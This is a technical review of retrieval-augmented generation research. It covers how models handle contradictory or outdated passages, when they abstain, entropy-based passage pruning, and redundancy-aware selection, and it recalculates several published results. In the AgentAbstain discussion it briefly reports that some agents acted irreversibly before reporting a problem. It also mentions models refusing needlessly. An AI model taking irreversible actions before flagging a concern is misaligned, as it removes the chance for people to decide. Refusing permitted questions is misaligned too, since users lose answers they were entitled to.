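Which candidate a model chose depended on details that should not matter. As in the repetition experiments, every open model favoured statements that appeared more often, and the effect of position varied between models. Qwen2.5-32B once justified its answer by saying that the statement was the most recent. When the same document was arranged differently, it gave another answer and said that this statement was the most frequent. A model can therefore sound certain about an answer that changes with such details.

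The invented names weren't neutral either. In the baseline arrangement, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing "Zequarith" were 8% of its odds of choosing "Dralveth". A test that used unfamiliar names for old and new facts would therefore need to swap which name was old and which was new.

Kurfalı and Östling also compared each written answer with the candidate the model gave the highest probability. The two matched in 67.9% of cases on average. Some of the mismatches come from refusals, but a distribution over fixed candidates still may not predict what a model will write.

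Conflict doesn't always make answers less stable, since in GroupQA an opening document on each side made them harder to change.

In a follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), the same researchers put two conflicting names into collections of news articles. For example, one article might say that John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax, while another named someone else. They questioned 12 models, including GPT-5.2, and instructed them to answer with only the full name.

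In collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 2 of 3,000 answers when the prompt asked for a short answer. When the researchers removed that instruction, it gave both in 1,113 answers (37%) but still gave a single name in the other 63%. The smaller GPT-5-nano gave both names in 1 answer with the instruction and 367 without it. A request for a short answer can therefore hide a conflict that the model would otherwise have reported.

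The researchers set the reasoning models to their lowest effort, so more reasoning might help. They cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who found that the best models caught about 60% of inserted contradictions when the prompt asked for them, but that is a different task from reporting a contradiction while answering an ordinary question.

To test whether language affected which name a model chose, the researchers swapped the languages of the two conflicting sentences. Language decided only a minority of cases, but in those, models generally disfavoured names in Russian text. Weak Russian doesn't explain the bias, because the models could usually find a name in Russian text when there was no competing text in another language.

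### Noticing a contradiction without acting on it

A model may mention a contradiction and still give a recommendation that ignores it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested for this with six invented conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each conversation had four steps:

1. The user asks a general question.
2. The user asks a more specific one.
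3. The user asks the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence.
4. The user asks what to do.

At each step, the system retrieved five documents and kept those from earlier steps in the prompt. The researchers made some documents in the collection misleading and varied the steps at which these could appear. The main test used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Keyword matching identified third-step answers that acknowledged a contradiction. A small language model then classified the advice at the fourth step as dangerous or not.

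| Model | Acknowledged a contradiction | Dangerous advice, according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |

The models that acknowledged contradictions most often also gave the most dangerous advice, but both measurements are unreliable. The word "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the acknowledgements. In a sample of 194 answers, the automated judge rated 41% dangerous, while human annotators rated only 15% dangerous. The judge often marked answers as dangerous because they discussed a risk, even when they advised against taking it.

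Human labels for 450 pairs of answers give better evidence. For each of the four models, the rate of dangerous advice after an answer that acknowledged a contradiction was within 2.2 percentage points of the rate after an answer that didn't. There is no sign that mentioning a contradiction made the later advice safer, though there were too few labelled answers per model to rule out a moderate benefit.

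The researchers also tried four added instructions. These told the model to be sceptical, allowed it to express uncertainty, asked it to consider the sources and how recent they were, or had it reconcile the evidence before answering. All of them increased acknowledgement, but their effects on the advice varied:

- For Qwen2.5-7B, permission to express uncertainty reduced dangerous advice from 15% to 8% according to human annotators, without increasing needless refusals. An instruction to reconcile the evidence first helped less and led to more refusals.
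- For Mistral-7B, the automated judge found that the instruction to reconcile raised dangerous advice from 18% to 57%. Human annotators found almost no change, from 6% to 5%.
- For Llama-3-8B, every instruction increased dangerous advice according to the automated judge. Given the false alarm for Mistral, this may not be a real effect.

Permission to express uncertainty is therefore the most promising of these instructions, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one model.

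Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap between noticing a contradiction and acting on it widens as models grow. Among Qwen2.5 answers that acknowledged a contradiction, human annotators rated 33% dangerous for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 54%, 77% and 91% for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These figures come from a small, targeted sample, so the rise with size is suggestive at best. They also can't be typical rates, since the annotators rated only 15% of the 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary answers dangerous.

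The team also looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B. The model's relative attention to words such as "conflicting" was two to four times as high when it wrote dangerous advice as when it wrote safe advice. The researchers infer that the model detected the contradiction but did not use it when choosing what to recommend. If an automated judge labeled the answers, there is a simpler explanation. That judge tends to mark discussions of risk as dangerous, and a model discussing the conflict will naturally attend to the words describing it.

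### Four kinds of error

Contradictory passages can lead to at least four kinds of error, only some of which are hallucinations. Suppose the prompt contains the Hartwell library's old page, which lists a 6 p.m. closing time, and this spring's notice, which lists 5 p.m.

| Error | Example answer | Supported by a passage? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong passage | "6 p.m." | Yes, the old page | No |
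| Blending two passages | "5.30 p.m." | No | Yes |
| Inventing an answer | "8 p.m." | No | Yes |
| Abstaining needlessly | "I can't tell" | Gives no closing time | No |

Kurfalı and Östling make a similar distinction in their 2026 talk. They use "conflict blindness" for cases where a model gives an answer that one part of the context supports but ignores incompatible evidence, and reserve "hallucination" for unsupported answers.

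An answer that gives both times and explains that they conflict is not a blend in this sense. It may be the best answer if neither passage has a date. The "several candidates" column in the Xaltruvia experiment therefore mostly counts desirable responses and can't be used to estimate how often models blend passages.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* has the best counts of separate errors, which come from its four-statement prompts. The table covers the version with both the old and the new statement. In an earlier trial, the researchers used a prompt that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when in doubt.

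| Model and prompt | New value | Old value | "UNKNOWN" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, final prompt | 33 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, final prompt | 65 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, earlier prompt | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

With the final prompt, every error in the official count comes from choosing the wrong passage. With the earlier prompt, 27 of 65 errors (42%) do, and the other 38 (58%) come from abstaining needlessly. The mix of errors therefore depends heavily on the instructions. Encouraging a model to abstain can reduce both wrong and correct answers.

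In these cases, the model seems to have abstained mostly when a statement contradicted its prior. Conflict between the statements was not the main cause of these abstentions. Under the earlier prompt, the model also answered "UNKNOWN" to 34 of the 74 questions when the new statement appeared with three unrelated ones, and to 46 when it appeared alone. However, it answered 25 of the 26 single-value questions correctly from one statement.

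Blending was rare, but the official count had no category for it. The researchers checked by hand and found one answer in the old-and-new version that contained both values. Asked who wrote *Our Mutual Friend*, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the new value, Charles Darwin, and then called it incorrect and "replaced by Charles Dickens". This is closer to confusion about which value replaced which than to a true blend. Names and places also leave little room for blending, since there is no natural midpoint between Paris and Harare. Numbers, dates and summaries may produce more blends, so this result is weak evidence of how common blends are elsewhere.

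Invention was rare in these short prompts too, with no unrelated answers in the table's 222 cases. In *WikiContradict* (2024), human graders assessed answers based on two contradictory Wikipedia passages. With one prompt, they rated 12.5% of GPT-4's answers correct and 81.3% partly correct, which leaves about 6% incorrect. They rated 54.2% of Llama-3-70B's answers correct and the other 45.8% partly correct. Partly correct answers may be those that give only one side of the contradiction, in which case one-sided answers were much more common than inventions there as well.

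Longer prompts can make a model more likely to give neither of the conflicting answers. With 25,000 words of news, the small model Yi-1.5-9B gave neither of the two conflicting names in 55% of cases, compared with 2% at 1,000 words. GPT-5-mini gave neither name in only 2 of 3,000 answers at 25,000 words. The count doesn't separate invented names from refusals, so it can't show how much of the increase was hallucination.

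These shares apply to simple questions with one or two stated values. No experiment here measures all four errors in ordinary RAG use, but where researchers could count them, models chose one passage more often than they invented an answer. Models also seem to miss subtle conflicts more often than obvious ones. *Who's Who* (2024) found that models generally did better on questions whose passages gave more conflicting answers, perhaps because the conflict is then easier to notice.

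### Answering when the passages are not enough

When the passages don't settle a question, a model should usually say so. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models do. The paper calls context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definitive answer, whether or not that answer is true. Context can be insufficient because it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

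By this definition, an outdated page on its own is sufficient context because it gives a clear answer, but two undated pages with different closing times are not. Adding dates can make the context sufficient, because the reader can then use the closing time from the newer page.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the context for each question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of a difficult 115-question test set. They then sorted models' answers into correct answers, abstentions and everything else, which they called hallucinations. Their definition is broader than the one in the table of errors above because it includes answers copied from a wrong or outdated passage.

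Adding passages made models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this change is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of retrieved text may make a model more confident. The study doesn't report contradictory passages separately from missing information, so it can't show which of the two causes more of these errors.

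Models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the context was insufficient, partly from their training and partly by guessing among a few options or filling a gap in the passages. A system that refused all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the generator's own estimate that its answer is correct and the label for sufficient context. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high.

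Adding the sufficiency label to the generator's estimate raised accuracy on answered questions by up to about 10 points for Gemma 27B on one dataset. The label did not improve accuracy on another dataset, where that model answered only 18.4% of questions correctly. The researchers also trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". These models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

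Later work finds that models also often fail to abstain in other settings. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-4o chose that option more often than any other model tested, but only 38.2% of the time. Training models to reason step by step may make the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found that such training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average.

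A test that rewards only abstention would favour a model that refuses everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but decline or ask for clarification in the other. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but in the task the agent should not complete, the official registry lists 2025.

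Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Conflicting evidence is only one of eight reasons to abstain in this test, so the overall score doesn't measure how well models handle contradictions in particular. Some agents reported the problem only after taking an irreversible action. A test that checks only the final answer could count this as a successful abstention.

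## Can passages be filtered by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty?

A system can remove harmful passages before the generator reads them, instead of relying on the generator to abstain or resolve a conflict. Information Gain Pruning (Song et al., January 2026) keeps a passage only if it makes the generator more certain of its answer.

Answers improved on all five question sets tested. However, the reported token counts imply that the stricter version of the filter removed every passage for about two-thirds of the questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model's own knowledge.

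### One probe for each passage

The method replaces the reranking step with a series of short trial answers, or probes.

1. The generator answers the question without any passage. It always picks the most probable token and stops after at most 32 tokens. The average normalised entropy of these tokens, taken over the 128 most probable options at each step, is U(q).
2. The generator answers again with a single passage d in the prompt, and the system calculates U(q | d) in the same way. It repeats this for each of the N candidate passages.
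3. The information gain of a passage is the amount by which it lowers the average: IG(d) = U(q) − U(q | d).
4. The system sorts the passages by gain and discards those below a threshold. The main experiments used thresholds of 0 and 0.05.
5. Truncation keeps at most M of the remaining passages, and the generator writes its final answer from them.

The method needs only the token probabilities, with no training or labelled data. In an invented example, a system applies it to three of the passages about the Hartwell library, with a threshold of 0.05. Without any passage, the normalised entropy is 0.20.

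| Passage | Entropy with the passage | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: page from three years ago, 6 p.m. | 0.06 | 0.14 | Kept, first |
| D: notice from this spring, 5 p.m. | 0.08 | 0.12 | Kept, second |
| A: events listing, no closing time | 0.22 | −0.02 | Removed |

The filter correctly removes distractor A. But if the budget allows only one passage, the generator receives the outdated page. If it allows two or more, the generator receives both closing times and has to resolve the conflict itself.

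U(q) is the same for every passage, so ranking by information gain is equivalent to ranking by lowest entropy, as Hsu and colleagues point out. The probe without a passage matters only for the threshold.

A threshold of 0.05 is stricter than it looks. Normalising divides the entropy by ln 128, or 4.85, so a passage has to lower the entropy by an average of 0.24 nats per token. If the model is unsure only of the hour in an eight-token answer, and is evenly split between "5" and "6", a passage that removes all the doubt has a gain of 0.018, so the filter discards it. To pass, a passage usually has to make the model more certain of many tokens, including those that affect only the phrasing.

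### What the probes cost

The generator runs N + 1 probes for N candidate passages before it writes the answer. The published token savings cover only the final prompt. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the probes can run in parallel and use about as much computation as other methods that score passages with a language model.

The filter's total token use can be estimated from the reported figures. With BM25 keyword search, the average prompt has 216.6 tokens with one passage and 836.9 with five, so each passage adds about 155 tokens. To probe five passages, the generator reads about 775 tokens of retrieved text, the same amount as in an ordinary five-passage prompt. The final prompt then adds about 141 tokens from passages that passed the stricter filter. In total, the generator reads about 18% more retrieved text than it would without the filter, and it also writes up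 to 192 tokens of trial answers.

Filtering doesn't reduce the computation spent reading passages at any threshold, because the generator has to read every candidate once before the system can discard it. The final prompt is shorter, though, which can help if the final answer is long, or if the probes run in parallel and speed matters more than total computation. A smaller model could run the probes with less computation, but the gain would then measure the reduction in that model's uncertainty, not the generator's.

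### Results on five question sets

The evaluation used 41,762 questions from Natural Questions (NQ, real search queries), TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (often obscure subjects), SQuAD and AmbigQA (ambiguous questions). The system searched about 21 million 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using either BM25 or Contriever, which matches passages by meaning. Qwen2.5-7B generated the answers. The table shows F1 averaged over the five datasets.

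| Method | BM25, one passage allowed | BM25, five allowed | Contriever, one allowed | Contriever, five allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search order | 0.221 | 0.288 | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Trained relevance reranker | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.216 | 0.232 |
| Reordering by gain, no threshold | 0.249 | 0.288 | 0.203 | 0.234 |
| Filter with threshold 0 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| Filter with threshold 0.05 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.277 | 0.282 |

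With five passages allowed, the stricter filter raised F1 by 12% for BM25 and 19% for Contriever, and cut the final prompt by 76% and 78%, respectively. With this many questions, the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. In further tests on NQ with one passage allowed, the filter also helped smaller Qwen models and several Llama models. Qwen2.5-1.5B with the filter scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B without it.

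Reordering passages by gain alone had no effect when the budget allowed five passages. When the budget allowed one, it improved on the original order but was less effective than a trained relevance reranker. The advantage of Information Gain Pruning therefore comes from discarding passages.

### Why did removing passages help?

Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing redundant and conflicting passages that would have made the generator less certain. Several of their results fit this explanation poorly.

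Without the filter, increasing the budget from one passage to five raised F1 from 0.221 to 0.288 with BM25 and from 0.189 to 0.236 with Contriever. The extra passages may still have made the answers to some questions worse, but they helped on average.

The failure of reordering at a budget of five is also weak evidence about which passages are useful. On every question set, all the reordering methods have the same average prompt length as the original search, to a tenth of a token. This implies that there were only five candidates, so each method gave the generator the same five passages in a different order.

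The paper doesn't report how many passages survived the filter, but the token counts allow an estimate. With BM25, the instructions and question take up about 62 tokens, and the rest is retrieved text, at about 155 tokens per passage.

| Search method and threshold | Questions with a passage, one allowed | Average number of passages, five allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, threshold 0 | 83% | 2.9 |
| BM25, threshold 0.05 | 35% | 0.9 |
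| Contriever, threshold 0 | 83% | 2.7 |
| Contriever, threshold 0.05 | 31% | 0.8 |

If the candidates are the same at both budgets, a question left with no passages at a budget of one also has none at a budget of five. With BM25 and the stricter threshold, the filter therefore removed every passage for about 65% of questions, and its main effect was to switch off retrieval for them. The remaining 35% kept 2.6 passages on average.

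For those questions, the generator could answer only from its own knowledge. On TriviaQA, with Contriever and one passage allowed, the stricter filter raised F1 from 0.357 to 0.481, although only about 19% of the questions had a passage. Even if the model had scored a perfect 1 on that 19%, it must have averaged at least 0.36 on the other 81%, so at least 60% of the total score came from questions it answered without any evidence.

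The published tables contain no baseline without retrieval, so it is unclear how Qwen2.5-7B would have scored with no passages for any question. This comparison may be especially important because the final prompt told the model to answer using only the information in the documents. A model that follows this instruction may refuse to answer when the passages are useless, even if it knows the answer, but may be more willing to answer from memory when the document list is empty. Removing useless passages could then raise F1 even if those passages had never made the model less certain.

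But the model's own knowledge doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Song and colleagues tried a range of thresholds with one passage allowed, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.05 and gradually fell at higher ones on all five question sets. A high enough threshold removes every passage, so the decline suggests that the passages still present at 0.05 were helping. The search method also still mattered. The average F1 gap between BM25 and Contriever was 0.032 without the filter and 0.035 with it, and it would have been zero if every answer had come from the model's memory.

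Two further tests would help separate the explanations. In the first, the model would answer every question without passages. The second would use only U(q), supplying all five passages when the model is uncertain and none when it is certain. If this rule worked as well as the full filter, the probes with individual passages would be unnecessary. *L-RAG*, which uses a similar rule, made fewer retrievals than ordinary RAG and was about as accurate.

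### A confident prior blocks its own correction

Entropy can't fall below zero, so no passage can have a gain larger than U(q). If the model's own answer has a normalised entropy below 0.05, the stricter filter therefore discards every passage, whatever it contains. This may partly explain why so many questions were left with no passages.

Discarding every passage is harmless when the model is already right, but the filter also tends to discard passages that would correct a confident mistake. This is a problem because supplying newer facts is one of the main reasons to use retrieval. Suppose the model has learned a library's old closing time and answers "6 p.m." with an entropy of 0.03. A notice giving the new time can reduce the entropy by at most 0.03, so any threshold above 0.03 removes it. If the model instead splits its probability between the two times after reading the notice, the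 entropy rises, the gain is negative, and even a threshold of 0 removes the notice.

Song and colleagues suggest two safeguards. A system could use the filter mainly for questions with high U(q), or return to an ordinary relevance ranking when too few passages pass the threshold. Either safeguard would let a correction reach the generator in the library example. The main experiments appear to have used neither, given their low token counts.

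### Does a better ranking produce better answers?

The paper's other main claim is that the relevance of the retrieved passages is a poor guide to the quality of the answer. Its measure of relevance is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for rankings. Annotators first give each passage a relevance label, such as 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. A passage with label rel at position i then contributes to the sum

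DCG@k = Σ (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

over the first k positions. Dividing by the highest possible sum gives NDCG@k, which runs from 0 to 1. If a question has one relevant passage, the score is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.39 when it comes fifth and 0 when it is missing from the top k.

The team compared NDCG with F1 for seven methods, using 2,724 questions from NQ and the same five BM25 candidates for each method.

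| Method | NDCG, one passage allowed | F1, one allowed | NDCG, five allowed | F1, five allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.0519 | 0.1761 | 0.0816 | 0.2298 |
| BGE (trained reranker) | 0.0904 | 0.2172 | 0.0996 | 0.2312 |
| Cross-encoder (trained reranker) | 0.0918 | 0.2208 | 0.1008 | 0.2295 |
| YesNo (a language model judges relevance) | 0.0542 | 0.1910 | 0.0826 | 0.2314 |
| QLM (probability of the question given the passage) | 0.0591 | 0.1898 | 0.0845 | 0.2329 |
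| Information Gain Pruning, threshold 0 | 0.0716 | 0.2400 | 0.0841 | 0.2535 |
| Information Gain Pruning, threshold 0.05 | 0.0417 | 0.2610 | 0.0464 | 0.2675 |

Song and colleagues compare the two scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They describe the correlation as weak with one passage and negative with five. Recalculating it from the table gives 0.11 and −0.54, respectively.

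But the pattern depends heavily on the two versions of the paper's own method. Without them, the correlation with one passage allowed is 0.90, so the rankings with higher NDCG did tend to produce better answers. With five passages allowed, the correlation is −0.30, but this means little because the five remaining methods supply the same passages and their F1 scores differ by at most 0.0034.

The stricter filter's low NDCG may also be misleading. Judging by the token counts, when one passage was allowed, the filter supplied one for only about 28% of NQ questions. If an empty list counts as zero, which is the usual convention, the passages it did supply had an average NDCG of about 0.15, almost three times BM25's average over all questions. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the filter may have selected passages that were more relevant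 than average and scored poorly because it supplied so few.

All the NDCG values are surprisingly low. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), which adds missing relevance labels to existing datasets, BM25 scores about 0.27 on NQ. That figure covers the top ten results instead of five, but the cut-off alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The labels in the pruning experiment may not match how it splits Wikipedia into passages, in which case many passages containing an answer would count as irrelevant.

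*CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, found closer agreement between relevance and answer quality. It sampled ten answers without a passage and ten with each candidate, then grouped them by meaning. Passages that increased the share of answers in the largest group moved up the ranking, and those that reduced it moved down. The generator then read the top five of ten candidates. Across seven ranking methods and 2,728 NQ questions, this raised average F1 from 14.74 to 15.17 on a scale of 0 to 100. Methods with larger NDCG gains also tended to have larger F1 gains (rank correlation 0.93).

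The improvement was small for the amount of computation required. With ten candidates, the method can require 110 sampled answers per question, plus further calls to compare their meanings. With BM25, it improved the average NDCG of the three trained rerankers by at most 0.1%. A measure of the generator's certainty seems to add little when a good relevance model has already ordered the passages.

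Relevance and utility are still different, as passages A and B about the library show. But these experiments don't establish that choosing more relevant passages fails to improve answers.

### Copies, conflicts and partial evidence

Information Gain Pruning tests each passage alone, but the explanation for it is about the effect of several passages together. The tables don't include the generator's entropy with several passages in the prompt, so they don't show whether redundant and conflicting passages made the generator less certain, or whether the filter reversed this.

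Two identical copies of a passage have the same gain because the probes involve no random choice, so the filter keeps both or removes both. Two passages that contradict each other can both have a high gain if each states its answer clearly, as C and D do in the library example. The filter cannot detect redundancy or conflict, though it may still remove some of each by reducing the number of passages.

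Testing passages one at a time can also discard evidence that is useful only in combination. The question about the 1904 Olympics, for example, needs one passage for the state and another for its temperature. Neither passage answers the question alone, so both may have a low gain. This problem would barely show up in results on the five question sets, because none consists mainly of questions that require facts from several articles.

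A filter might also remove evidence for some valid interpretations of an ambiguous question, and AmbigQA consists of such questions. With a budget of five, the stricter filter raised F1 more on AmbigQA than on any other set, from 0.282 to 0.345 with BM25. However, the score uses only the best match among the reference answers. If these cover several interpretations, an answer that mentions only one can still get full marks, so removing evidence for the others need not lower the score.

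Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model how passages interact. They suggest measuring each passage's gain given the passages already selected, possibly with a penalty for redundancy. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which evidence to retrieve or verify next to gain the most information.

Measuring gain step by step would require many more probes. To select five passages from 20, a system would test 20 passages, then 19, and so on, for a total of 90 probes plus the one without evidence. It could also select the wrong passages. Suppose it has already selected the library's outdated page. Repetition often makes a model more certain, so a copy of that page may lower the entropy further and appear useful. The correct notice may raise the entropy by introducing a second closing time, so the system would keep the copy and discard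 the notice. A separate redundancy penalty could remove the copy but wouldn't restore the notice. Methods that score passages as a set need some measure other than certainty to avoid this error.

### Wrong answers can have high gains too

Song and colleagues warn that misleading but confident evidence can score well, and other experiments give an idea of how often this happens.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, compared seven measures of uncertainty with and without retrieved text. One was predictive entropy, which they estimated from the probabilities of ten sampled answers. On PopQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy fell from 1.29 without a document to 0.34 with a relevant one. It also fell to 1.11 with an irrelevant document, so part of the reduction may come from adding any text, relevant or not. Mistral's fell more with an irrelevant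 document, from 1.51 to 0.94.

The same study separated cases in which retrieval corrected an answer from cases in which it made a correct answer wrong. The table, calculated from the published pass rates, shows how often Llama 2's predictive entropy fell in each group.

| Effect of the retrieved text | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 77% | 70% | 88% |
| Right answer became wrong | 49% | 33% | 62% |

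A filter that kept all text lowering this measure would keep most of the helpful text but also between a third and three-fifths of the harmful text, so it would separate the two better than chance but far from reliably. The models are old and the measure is not identical to the one in Information Gain Pruning, so newer systems may have different error rates.

Hsu and colleagues compared their own method with fourteen others, including the ranking from Information Gain Pruning. Each method picked one of ten passages, and Llama-3.1-8B answered from that passage alone. The test used a stronger search model than BM25 or Contriever. It applied no threshold, so it evaluated the ranking but not the pruning.

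| How the system chose the passage | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.327 |
| First in the search results | 0.477 |
| Information Gain Pruning's ranking | 0.484 |
| The same ranking, with the answering prompt in the probes | 0.500 |
| Lowest entropy on the first token | 0.515 |
| Best of the ten, knowing the score of each | 0.729 |

Information Gain Pruning's published ranking scored only 0.007 higher than taking the first search result. That difference could be chance, since comparisons in this study typically have a margin of about 0.01. Part of the weakness came from using a bare prompt for the probes and a different one for the final answer. Using the answering prompt for both raised F1 to 0.500.

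Even the best of these entropy measures was no better than random choice at avoiding misleading passages. Choosing the passage with the lowest first-token entropy selected a misleading one for 30.3% of questions, compared with 28.9% for a random choice. The rate was above chance on three question sets and below it on two. Even so, this method led to a much higher F1 than random choice, probably because low entropy identifies passages that contain a definite answer, which excludes many useless passages but not misleading ones.

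The results also depend on the generator. On NQ, first-token entropy was clearly better than the first search result for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3.5-9B. However, averaging over all the answer's tokens beat the first search result by 0.040 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is some support for Information Gain Pruning, which used that model and averages over all tokens.

Uncertainty can also be a poor signal after generation. *INTRYGUE* (2026) examined the highest token entropy in each answer on a question-answering dataset and a news-summary dataset. The values overlapped heavily between answers that the supplied text supported and answers that it did not. High entropy therefore gave little warning of hallucination, meaning a lack of support from the text.

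### Making misleading passages less convincing

Hsu and colleagues tried to make entropy more informative by following each passage with a fixed warning that it may concern a similar entity but not the one in the question, and that its information might be outdated, fictional or misattributed. They wanted the warning to make the generator less certain about misleading passages while leaving it certain about good ones.

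They trained another language model to write the warning, rewarding it more for warnings that produced a larger increase in the difference in entropy between misleading and supporting passages. The final warning raised first-token entropy by an average of 0.258 nats on passages that led to wrong answers, but by only 0.007 nats on those that led to right ones.

With the warning, the share of misleading passages among those selected fell from 30.3% to 26.0%, and F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.534. A warning the researchers wrote by hand did not improve F1 (0.513), so the exact wording matters. The best wording also seems to depend on the model, because each of three generators did better with a warning trained for it, but some did worse with a warning trained for another.

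More than a quarter of the selected passages were still misleading. The warning describes general ways a passage can fail, but the generator may be unable to detect from the passage itself that a particular page is out of date.

### Measuring gain against the correct answer

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) scores a document by how much it changes the generator's confidence in the correct answer, so a document that makes the model confident in a wrong answer should score poorly. The correct answer isn't available for a new question, so the method uses the scores from questions with known answers to train a separate reranker. The reranker also removes the need to probe the generator with every passage when a new question is asked.

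*Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026), on systems that work with images as well as text, uses an even more direct label. A document counts as useful if the generator answers correctly when reading it. The paper objects to likelihood-based scores because they measure correctness only indirectly.

A reranker trained to predict gain can lose much of the benefit of knowing the correct answer. Hsu and colleagues tested GainRAG, a 2025 method that also measures gain against the correct answer and trains a reranker to predict it. On four of their question sets, using the correct answer to select passages gave a mean F1 of 0.621. Without the answer, the trained reranker reached 0.448, only slightly better than the 0.433 from taking the first search result. The reranker was small and learned from fewer than 2,000 questions, all from NQ, so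 more varied training data might narrow the gap.

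## Can duplicates be removed without losing evidence the answer needs?

Information Gain Pruning tests each passage alone, so it can't detect when two passages are copies. To remove duplicates, a system has to compare passages and choose them as a set. Selection then becomes an optimisation problem of finding the most valuable set that fits the token budget.

A system cannot try every set, because 50 candidates can form about 10 billion different sets of ten. It also cannot measure a set's value before the generator answers. Most filters therefore use relevance minus overlap as a substitute, and calculate both terms from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

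### Relevance minus overlap

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks passages one at a time. At each step it takes the passage d with the highest value of

λ sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max sim(d, c)

Here q is the question, c ranges over the passages already chosen, and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. Setting λ = 1 ranks passages by relevance alone, and setting λ = 0 ranks them by novelty alone.

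MMR was designed for people reading search results and for automatic summarisation. In a pilot study with five students, four preferred it to a standard ranking for a search task. Its clearest advantage was in summarising several news stories, which tend to repeat the same background. Carbonell and Goldstein wrote that a pure relevance ranking is very appropriate when few documents are relevant. Many RAG questions fit this description, because only one or two passages contain the answer.

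Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGReS*, give a score to the whole set C:

F(C) = α Σ sim(q, c) − β Σ sim(c, c′)

The first sum runs over the chosen passages and the second over every pair of them. Adding a passage x to the set changes the score by its marginal gain:

gain(x) = α sim(q, x) − β Σ sim(x, c)

The procedure is greedy. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the passage with the highest gain until the budget is full or no remaining passage has a positive gain.

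Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and the system has already chosen passage A, the events listing for the Hartwell library. The similarity values in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same listing in the newspaper | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 − 0.475 = 0.405 |
| D: this spring's notice, 5 p.m. | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select B next, but the overlap penalty puts D, which contains the answer, ahead of B. If β is below 0.28, B is still selected.

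### A penalty that depends on the budget

MMR penalises a passage only for its similarity to the closest one already chosen, but AdaGReS adds up its similarity to all of them. The penalty therefore grows with the set, and a β that suits three passages would shut out nearly everything after ten. Peng and colleagues set β for each question. They estimate the number of passages k that will fit, then choose β so that a typical passage has zero gain once the budget is full. If r is the candidates' average relevance and s is their average similarity to each other, this gives

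β = α r / ((k − 1) s)

With r = 0.7 and s = 0.5, β is 0.70 for a budget of three passages and 0.16 for ten. In the library example, the notice comes before the newspaper copy with the three-passage budget. With the ten-passage budget, the copy comes first, but both fit.

The published formula has (k − 1)/2 where the derivation gives k − 1, which doubles β. A typical passage then has zero gain once the prompt is about half full, so the procedure would tend to leave much of the budget unused.

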